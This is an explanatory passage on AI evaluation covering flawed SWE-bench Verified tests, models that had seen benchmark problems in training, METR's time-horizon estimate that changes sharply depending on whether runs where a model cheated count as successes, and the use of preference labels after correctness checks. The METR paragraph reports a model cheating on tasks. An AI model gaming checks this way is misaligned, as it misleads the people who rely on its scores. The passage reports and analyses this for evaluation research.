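SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share for the whole set is probably lower, since OpenAI chose problems with high failure rates, but these 82 problems alone make up 16% of the set.

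The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes unreasonable tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original solution will pass them, while a model that works out its own correct solution may fail and receive a lower score.

Even when a program can score an answer, people may disagree about what should count as success. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider the figures robust. A better answer key wouldn't settle the question, because someone has to read what the model did and decide whether it counts as doing the task.

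### What a correct result leaves out

An answer can pass a perfect check and still be poor. "No" is a correct reply to "Is 91 a prime number?", but a pupil learning about factors needs to see that 7 times 13 is 91. A program can pass every test and be so tangled that the next programmer can't safely change it. A report can get every fact right and still leave out what the user wanted to know.

People also don't always say everything they need. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller may be taking another medicine that contains the same drug. A careful pharmacist would ask about that, but a model gets no credit for asking if the answer key contains only the dose. Experts can include some of these needs in a rubric if they think of them in advance.

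Preference labels are well suited to these qualities once correctness has been checked. Developers could run the task check first, discard the answers that fail, and ask annotators to compare only those that pass. If both programs work, an annotator who prefers the more readable one is rewarding something useful. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn about presentation and helpfulness. Because none of its comparisons would include a wrong answer, it would need separate training on correctness.
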